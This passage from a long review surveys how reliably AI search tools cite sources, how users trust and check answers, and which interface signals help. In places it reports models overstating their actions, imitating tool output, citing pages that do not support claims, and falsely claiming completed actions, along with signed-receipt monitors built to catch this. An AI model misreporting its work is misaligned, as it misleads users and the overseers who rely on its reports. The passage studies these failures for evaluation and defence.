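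Missing pages are a larger source of uncertainty. Software failed to download the pages behind 36.8% of the citations, and after further exclusions the researchers could judge only 60% of the original 1.27 million. The share of unsupported citations would be about 18% if all the unjudged citations were sound and about 58% if none were, though neither extreme is realistic.

Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because forums and blogs, which often score badly, were the hardest to download. But about a quarter of the addresses that failed led to PDFs or office documents, and they note that the missing PDFs were concentrated among research and official sources. Leaving these out makes the suitability rate look worse. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and neither shows whether the missing pages supported the claims they were cited for.

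The paper also gives two figures for the share of users who encounter a bad citation, up to 96% in its abstract and up to 90% in its introduction. The detailed results support 96%, but as a share of answers from the worst model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. No model has a maximum of 90%, and the average across the ten models is about 88%. The study had no users, and a person who asks several questions could easily encounter a bad citation even with the best model.

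These rates are high partly because a single unsupported citation is enough for an answer to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 judged citations per answer, and 13.1% of them failed the fidelity test. If failures were independent, about 83% of its answers would contain at least one unsupported citation ($1 - 0.869^{12.7} \approx 0.83$), but the actual share was 62.9%. Failures probably cluster in certain answers, and answers also vary in how many citations they have. A product that cites fewer pages will look better on this measure even if its individual citations are no better.

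Answers with more citations are not clearly more or less reliable. In CiteTrace, unsupported citations fell from 33.7% in answers with up to five citations to 28.2% in those with more than twenty, but unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of deep research agents, found that factual accuracy fell as the agents searched more. The agents' links usually worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would have missed the errors.

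### Pages that AI wrote

A language model may have written the cited page itself. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary websites. They collected 26,266 different cited URLs, extracted the text from 19,154 of the pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated.

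| Product | Cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

According to Allaham and Diakopoulos, the rates in the table are shares of all the pages each product cited, including pages whose text they could not extract. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with the overall 16%.

Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts it was tested on. It failed to flag 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it misses the same share elsewhere and rarely flags human writing as AI-written, the true overall figure would be closer to 23%. This estimate assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm.

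The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The rest came from thousands of less cited sites. An AI-written page can be accurate, so citing one is not a fifth type of failure. But two pages written by similar models may repeat the same mistake, and a user who finds both could take them for independent confirmation.

### Legal and medical products

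Legal research tools search collections of real cases and laws, so they should rarely link to documents that don't exist. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the tools' answers were also correct. In 2024, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, lower than the rate for GPT-4 without a legal database.

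LexisNexis had advertised its linked legal citations as "hallucination-free". An answer can meet that promise in a narrow sense by linking to a real case, yet still misstate what the court decided. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists would miss the error. Retrieval from a trusted collection protects against invented and unsuitable sources much better than against unsupported claims.

The most detailed medical study, by Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Communications*, found a similar split. According to Rao and colleagues, models without web access gave valid addresses only 40–70% of the time, while models with retrieval avoided invented addresses. But even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support from the cited sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates can't be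 assumed to hold for current medical products.

### Audits from late 2026

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people than any specialised tool. In November 2026, Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support from the cited sources. If such errors were independent, a summary with six claims would have about an even chance of containing at least one:

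$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^6 \approx 51\%$$

The result looks much better than the 30.6% in CiteTrace, but it doesn't show that citations improved between spring and autumn, because it counts claims instead of citations and covers a different product. The CiteTrace questions also came from communities where expert knowledge matters, which probably made them harder than the average Google search.

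Even tests of the same company's models may not describe the product that people use. CiteTrace collected its answers through *APIs*, the interfaces that companies provide for software developers. In *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) describes research which found that OpenAI's API matched the websites ChatGPT cited more often than it matched the exact pages. A study that uses the API may therefore give a fair picture of the kinds of sites ChatGPT uses, but be less reliable on whether a particular page supports a particular claim.

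According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, collected 168 answers about the US midterm elections from seven chatbots before the vote. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but belonged to a partisan network. Such sites are hard to recognise from their names, and the chatbots told the reader that a cited site was partisan in only one answer. NewsGuard sells labels that warn readers about these sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

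## Do users trust these answers more than they should?

A citation that does not support its sentence misleads only readers who believe it. Measuring how much readers believe is harder than measuring how often citations fail, partly because researchers measure three different things. *Trust* is an attitude, such as the belief that an answer is accurate. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as adopting the answer as one's own. *Checking* means consulting another source before deciding whether to adopt the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also separates trust from reliance, and describes how people accept a system's wrong answers when they trust it too much and reject its right ones when they trust it too little.

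Users' trust in a chatbot does not always match how much they rely on its answers or check them. A student who distrusts a chatbot may still copy its answer ten minutes before a deadline, while a pharmacist who trusts it may check every dose because a mistake could kill someone.

High trust is a mistake only if the answers are less reliable than the user thinks. In the multiplication tests described earlier, a user who was 95% confident in each answer would have trusted the best model slightly too little and the small Qwen3.5-2B far too much.

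Whether users trust these answers too much also depends on what they trust them for. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1–2% of citations in chat systems with search were hallucinated, so users can usually trust that a link is real. The CiteTrace results showed that it is much more common for the linked page not to support the sentence that cites it.

Even a user with the right average level of trust can be badly informed. If a system is right 80% of the time and a user is 80% confident in every answer, the user's confidence matches the system's accuracy, but the user doesn't know which fifth of the answers to check.

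### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how confident people were on average in a model's answers and how well they could spot errors. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

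To measure how well people spotted errors, imagine drawing one right and one wrong answer at random. The score is the probability that the right answer received the higher confidence:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{confidence in the right answer} > \text{confidence in the wrong answer})$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Questions | Answers correct | Score from the model's own probabilities | Score from people's estimates |
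|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader through the explanations.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This result may not generalize, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the set had more hard questions than usual. People who had learned from everyday use that chatbots are mostly right would overestimate the models on this set, even if their expectations were reasonable elsewhere. The choice of questions does not as easily explain why participants were poor at spotting errors.

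In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations, and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People responded sensibly to such phrases. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth.

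Better estimates did not lead to better final answers, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. These participants trusted the model too much, but without another source, accepting its answers was still their best option.

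The models are now old, and newer ones would get more of these questions right. That would reduce overconfidence on this set, but it would not by itself help people recognise the remaining errors.

### The same text under different labels

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on trust in AI search. In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, each rated nine answers written by Google's AI search. Li and Aral randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. All the groups read the same text, but one saw it as a plain AI answer and the other five each saw it with one change.

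Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the average difference from the group that saw the plain AI answer.

| Change | Trust | Willingness to share |
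|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertain statements highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how the AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

People trusted the text slightly less when they believed AI had written it, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply in awe of AI. But the difference may be due to chance. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times, a difference at least this large appeared in 27% of the shuffles. They had reported it as significant in their main analysis, probably because that analysis did not adjust for each person having given nine ratings. The difference in willingness to share is better supported, since one that large arose by chance only 2.4% of the time.

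Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points, equivalent to one participant in eleven raising their rating by a full point. The effect is small but passed the shuffling test. To see whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers. In five of the nine topics the new link was broken, and in two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

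This result may not hold for answers with several bad links, because Li and Aral swapped only one link per answer. The others still worked, and a participant had to click the swapped one to notice. The data are also compatible with a loss of about 0.05 points, or half of what the references had added. The estimate for irrelevant pages alone is too imprecise to be informative.

Google's original answers on the two remaining topics were already faulty, which made them an accidental test. The answer on how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still significantly raised trust in this answer.

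Participants in the highlighting group saw orange on statements for which Google had found conflicting evidence or none. In some answers, green also marked statements with support. According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but no version had only green highlighting, so the experiment can't show the effect of high confidence alone. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If the two versions were about equally common, nearly all of the average drop in trust came from the orange-only version. Lower trust may also have been the right response, since Li and Aral put orange on claims they had found to be disputed.

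The explanation, adapted from Google's own, described how the system works and listed its strengths and weaknesses. It had no effect on average, but it raised both trust and willingness to share among people who had never used generative AI.

Showing the percentage of other users who were satisfied with an answer had an average effect on trust close to zero, because the average combined high percentages (65% to 95%) with low ones (5% to 35%). Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages. All the percentages were drawn at random, so this is clear evidence that a number unrelated to an answer's accuracy can change how much users trust it.

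Li and Aral's experiment shows what raises or lowers trust, but not whether trust was too high. That would require comparing each person's confidence with the accuracy of the answers, as Steyvers and colleagues did. The nine topics also limit the results, because many people already have opinions on them and several of the questions have no agreed answer. The topics were gun control, universal healthcare, immigration and jobs, oversight of the police, taxes on the wealthy, inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the harmful effects of climate change. References raised trust significantly on only three of them: inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI. Li and Aral warn that results may differ outside the United States and for everyday questions, such as which product to buy or how to fix something at home.

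### What people report and what they do

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025 who used an AI system at least once a month. It found that 94.7% said they sometimes verified its answers, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and reading what other people had written on the topic.

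The 94.7% includes everyone between "never" and "always", so a person who once checked an answer counts the same as one who checks nearly every answer. Other surveys used a stricter standard and got much lower figures. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites one by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. Both results can be true if most people check occasionally but few do so regularly.

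Browsing records show that people very rarely use the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview.

| What the user did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
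|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a link in the search results | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences between the two kinds of page remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the type of query and for individual habits. The study can't show that AI Overviews caused the differences, because Google may add overviews to questions that a short answer can settle. The 1% figure also covers only the first three cited links. The researchers collected the result pages in April, so some pages may have differed from what people saw in March.

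Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched people use nine chat systems, including the July 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked participants to judge whether the answers were accurate, which should have encouraged checking. Even so, the rates at which participants hovered over references or clicked on them were low, and the highest, for ChatGPT, were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study had only 12 participants, all undergraduates, which is too few to rank the systems, but its low rates agree with the much larger browsing study.

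### Why few clicks do not prove overtrust

Opening a source takes time and often isn't worth it. As with the choice between an imitation calculator and a real one, it depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Unlike a real calculator, though, a check may miss the mistake. If 10% of answers are wrong and a check catches half of these, a user avoids one mistake for every 20 checks. At two minutes per check, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse than losing 40 minutes. Never opening a source may therefore be sensible for questions about an actor's age, but it would be reckless for questions about the dose of a medicine.

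People often click on nothing in ordinary search too. In the browsing study, they clicked on no result in 85% of visits to pages without an AI Overview, perhaps because the extracts on the page had already answered their question or because they rephrased the query. A user may also know enough to recognise the answer as right, or find the name of the cited website reassuring. A click does not prove that someone checked the answer, since people also open links to read more about a subject.

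The most important reason for caution is that people can check an answer without using its citations. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which pages people opened while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Only 1% of the pages they visited outside AI tools came from links the chatbot supplied. Counting only clicks on citations would have missed almost all of this checking.

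Longer reading times and extra clicks are equally hard to interpret. Li and Aral report that participants who trusted the answers more spent less time on them, and suggest that these participants may have read less critically. But each extra point of trust was associated with only 1.1 seconds less per answer, and differences in trust accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in time.

### Who checks, and what a warm tone changes

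Yazan and colleagues studied trust, reliance and checking in the same people. Each of 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers had arranged for three of the suggestions to be right and three wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button to search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

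Whether participants looked beyond AI tools depended far more on the person than on the question. There were 82 who opened at least one outside page for all six questions, and 63 who never opened any. Participants were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. If users can't recognise a doubtful answer, they can't limit their checking to the answers that need it.

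Participants who reported more trust in chatbots opened fewer outside pages. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing trust drives the decision to check. But they measured trust after the task, so checking could also have changed how much people trusted the chatbot, for example by lowering the trust of someone who had just found several mistakes.

Checking answers did not reliably help. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, though those who made more use of other AI tools were. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. The correct answer to the plant question was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela above it. A web search would probably have been more useful on easier questions.

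The experiment also tested the chatbot's tone. About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the others used one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm tone did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

The estimated effect was almost the same size for right and wrong answers, so warmth may make people more agreeable in general without making wrong answers particularly persuasive. Yazan and colleagues consider the effect especially worrying because it was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for right ones. Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

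Some participants trusted the chatbot too little. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them avoid wrong answers but also led them to reject correct ones. Yazan and colleagues also count checking every answer as a sign of too little reliance. That seems harsh here, because the chatbot was wrong half the time and participants had no way of knowing when. Checking every answer would be excessive with a system that was almost always right.

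These participants probably checked more than people do at home. They knew the extension was recording their browsing, they earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and every question came with a search button. Many other people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Scepticism and learning from mistakes

Several results suggest that users don't believe everything a chatbot writes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, people rated AI answers an average of 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.1 for trustworthiness. About 81% recalled receiving false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. When asked why they double-checked answers, 38.9% chose the importance of the subject as one of their reasons. More people said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice (79%) than about everyday information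 (59%). In a separate experiment by the same team, people were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the signs of confidence or sources that came with them.

Ryser and colleagues found similar caution when they surveyed 192 people, mostly German and Swiss, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Some adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent would trust a model completely if a mistake didn't matter, but only 70–80% if the answer had to be correct.

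That respondent's reply is puzzling if taken literally, because higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be true. They do mean that a person should be surer of it before acting. The respondent was probably describing a sensible rule for when to rely on an answer, but calling it trust. Researchers who ask only about trust in their surveys can easily confuse the two.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that experience with hallucinations leads people to calibrate their trust rather than reject the technology altogether. Their data are better evidence that people don't reject the technology than that they calibrate their trust. The survey did not measure how accurate the answers were, so the 49% whose trust stayed the same could include both people who were already suitably cautious and people who had learned nothing. The sample came largely from a university's channels and LinkedIn, and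 82% of respondents already knew about hallucinations. A few lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with AI advisers of different quality. Participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when the conversation was interactive and the person was already confident of the right answer.

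This makes it less reassuring that 81% had noticed errors, because they could report only the ones they had caught. If a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and a user notices one mistake in five, the user sees errors in only 2% of answers and may reasonably conclude that the other 98% are right. How many errors a user notices also depends on the task. Users find out immediately when a program crashes, and within the hour when a restaurant is closed, but they may never discover a wrong date in a school essay.

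## Which interface designs show users what the system did?

Users might catch more mistakes if the interface showed how the system produced each answer. How much they can conclude from this information depends on its source. The model writes some of it as part of its reply, separate software computes confidence estimates from the model's probabilities, and the harness records tool calls.

| Signal | Who produces it | Example | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
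|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the reply | The model | "I checked three websites" or "I'm not sure, but…" | Only that the model wrote these words | That a tool ran, or that the stated doubt matches the real chance of error |
| Confidence estimate | Software that reads the model's probabilities | "85% confident" | How often similar text was right in earlier tests | Whether this statement is right, or where it came from |
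| Tool record | The harness | "Search returned 18 results, no page opened" | Which tools ran, with what input and what result | That the answer follows from the result |

Because replies can overstate what the system can do, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that systems need to communicate their abilities outside the conversation. For example, a chat window could show "Web search: off" beside the text box, in an area the model cannot write to.

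Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, give an example of a computed confidence estimate. They collected 7,059 pieces of text from 150 AI-written answers, and a second model with web search labelled each piece as supported or not. They then fitted a formula that predicts these labels from measurements taken while the first model was writing, such as the probabilities of its words. For a new piece of text $i$, the priority for checking is

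$$S_i = 1 - P(\text{supported} \mid x_i, g_i)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the measurements and $g_i$ for the type of text, such as a single detail or a whole sentence. The formula has no access to the facts themselves. If a model gives a high probability to the name of a chief executive who has since left, the estimate may be high as well.

### How people read expressions of confidence

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about designs for showing a chatbot's confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident it was, but they disagreed about what this meant. Their descriptions suggest at least four readings of "85% confident":

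- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the answer is accurate.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer.

Several participants switched between readings of high confidence during the interview. One took it to mean "you double-checked, you verified", which is the most dangerous reading because it gives people a reason not to check.

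In June 2025, the team showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with no signal or with one of five: a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

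The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the signals did not indicate whether an answer was right. People still rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence signals affected people's judgement about as much as actual correctness did.

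The type of signal made little difference. Plain labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. These small differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust then rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

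That result is weak evidence about whether confidence signals are useful, because people need them before they know the correct answer. The experiment also can't show whether accurate signals would help. Testing that would require confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and participants to act on what they read.

#### Doubt expressed in words

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without showing them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. The doubts may also have led people to reject some correct answers, but since accuracy rose, they must have prevented more mistakes than they caused.

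*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that how often people relied on an answer depended on its opening phrase. They relied on it 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's". Two phrases that mean nearly the same thing, "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's", had rates of 52% and 68%. The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between these two may be only four judgements.

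Such phrases help only if they match the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues repeated their test with 81 more people and less formulaic phrases, and matched wording again improved people's estimates.

#### Numbers and highlights

Displaying a model's stated confidence can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared people before and after they saw a model's answer, shown either alone or with its stated confidence.

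| What people saw | Their accuracy, before and after | Their confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| The answer and the model's confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

Both groups were more confident than their accuracy justified, by about 9 percentage points when shown only the answer and 15 when also shown the model's confidence.

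Highlighting can draw attention to specific doubtful statements, but it has drawbacks. Li and Aral found that highlights on uncertain claims lowered trust. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlights made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. The effect also depends on which unit of text is marked. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marks on individual tokens agreed with the AI more often, and were more confident in their own final answers, than people who saw marks on relations in the text.

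*U-Lens* goes further than highlighting by ranking the doubtful parts of a long answer, explaining what might be wrong with each and suggesting how to check it. Mei and colleagues compared it with a simpler design that used the same formula to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each of 18 participants used both designs and could check five statements with each.

| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
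|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct verdicts after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in correct verdicts could be due to chance. About 97% of the statements that participants checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every one of them wrong would have been correct 97% of the time. Participants were correct 72.5% of the time, which suggests that the design was much better at directing them to an error than at helping them recognise it. Six participants also worried that it narrowed their attention or broke up their reading. One admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully.

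### Sources, layouts and quoted passages

A source lets the user check a statement against something other than the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. In the study, 308 people each answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional chatbot suggested the right answer to half the questions and the wrong answer to the rest. Some suggestions came with an explanation, three links, or both.

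| Shown with the suggestion | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Sources reduced both kinds of mistake, whereas an explanation made people more likely to accept the suggestion whether it was right or wrong. The best design therefore depends on how often the system is right. If it is right with probability $a$, the share of correct final answers would be

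$$\text{sources: } 0.734a + 0.318(1-a) \qquad \text{both: } 0.799a + 0.231(1-a)$$

The two are equal at $a \approx 0.57$. Above that, adding an explanation to the sources produces more correct answers overall, but people also accept more of the system's mistakes. This assumes people would behave the same way with a more reliable system, which the experiment did not test.

The sources in this experiment were probably better than usual. The links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. In CiteTrace, almost a third of the citations did not support their sentence. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People gave the right answer 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, though this may be partly because more careful people click more. Some participants said they found an answer more credible simply because it came with sources.

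Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions, which would help the many readers who missed them.

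#### Where to put the citations

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of presenting the same source details. Each of the 372 participants wrote a short essay on a policy question with a chatbot's help and had to cite at least four sources. In the table, a reading session means that a participant opened a source to read it.

| Layout | How the user sees source details | Reading sessions per person | Total reading time |
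|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible | In a list that opens with a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | On a card that appears when the pointer is over a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | On cards below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | On cards beside the sentences that cite them | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The layout that hid the details led people to open the most sources. They may not have checked more, though, because users of the other layouts could read an extract on the card without opening anything. On average, participants saw about 26 citations and opened only a few in any layout. The layouts did not differ significantly in how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it.

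The sidebar helped with essays when there were many citations. A language model scored the essays for critical thinking, and He and Liu estimated the difference between the sidebar and the collapsible layout as roughly

$$-0.36 + 0.02n$$

where $n$ is the number of citations in the chatbot's replies. The sidebar was therefore worse with few citations and better above about 18, though rounding in the published figures means that the true crossover could be anywhere from about 14 to 24. The study did not plant errors in the chatbot's replies, so it can't show which layout best helps people reject wrong answers or accept right ones.

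#### Showing the passage itself

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred short extracts from the source over a bare link, because an extract shows which part of a page the answer relies on. Placing the extract beside the claim lets the user compare the two without opening another page.

A model that writes out a quotation can change or invent words. If the harness has stored the page, it can search the page for the quotation and display it only if the words match exactly. This is a stronger check than testing whether a web address works, because it shows that the quoted words are on the page. The reader still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, whether its context changes its meaning, and whether the page is reliable.

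### What a tool record proves

Every entry in a complete record of the PayPal question described earlier would be true, and the answer would still be wrong. The record covers what the search returned, but the model also drew on the rest of the conversation and its weights, so the record can't show which of these the answer came from.

Users usually need to know whether the tool's results support the answer. If a tool returns 15°C and the reply gives 15°C, the record supports the reply, even if the model would have guessed the same figure without the tool. A useful record therefore shows both that the tool ran and what it returned.

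A log of tool calls also needs to include each call's input. In Gurram's experiment with altered tool calls, one wrong value in the first call raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs. A log that lists only "weather lookup: successful" would hide such an error.

Even the tool's input may differ from what the model wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) examined 47,828 terminal commands from real work sessions with coding agents. Claude Code's command tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained program code, special character sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. A record made before the alteration would show a command that never ran. These alterations also make it hard to identify what caused a failure. A review of the agents' transcripts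 attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, but the software between the model and the tool had caused more than half.

For a calculation, the interface can show the expression or program next to its output, so anyone can rerun it. It has to show them in a panel that only the harness can write to, because a model can imitate an output block, as happened in the chat logs from 2023 and 2024. Even a genuine output can come from a program that was wrong for the question.

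#### Signed receipts

A signature protects a tool record against forgery. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and hashes (short fingerprints) of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
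3. The model receives the output and the receipt's number. It writes its reply and labels each claim, for example as tool output, its own inference, an outside source or a report that nothing was found.
4. Software compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how well the receipts support them.

The model can invent a receipt number, but the software will find no receipt with that number. Basu writes that changing the recorded number of results would also invalidate the signature, but the paper's formula for the signature does not include that count. A checker could still recount the results from the stored output, because the signature covers the output's hash.

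Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 constructed replies with a planted error and 600 without one. It caught 94.2% of references to tools that had not run, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87.2%. NabaOS also flagged 4% of the correct replies. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, and the labels in step 3 still depend on the model, which can present an inference as tool output.

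Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tested a similar system on live agents. All tool calls pass through a separate program, which signs the receipts. A small language model then looks for claims in the agent's reply that an action was completed, such as sending an email, and the software searches the receipts for a matching successful call. In 60 runs, the system flagged 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones.

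At those rates, the warnings would soon lose their value if false claims were rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 replies contain one. The system would flag about 48 of these and about 363 of the other 950, so only about one warning in nine would be genuine. The false alarms come from how the system interprets the reply, since the program recorded the outcomes of all 40 calls correctly in a separate test. Gurram had a similar problem with a monitor that withheld suspicious answers. It did no better than withholding the same number of answers at random. Showing users the record itself avoids these errors, but users then have to compare it with the reply themselves.

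A signature doesn't make the tool honest or its data correct. Basu and Maxwell both acknowledge that a tool returning false data will still receive a valid receipt. Maxwell's record is complete only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools.

### When a tool finds nothing

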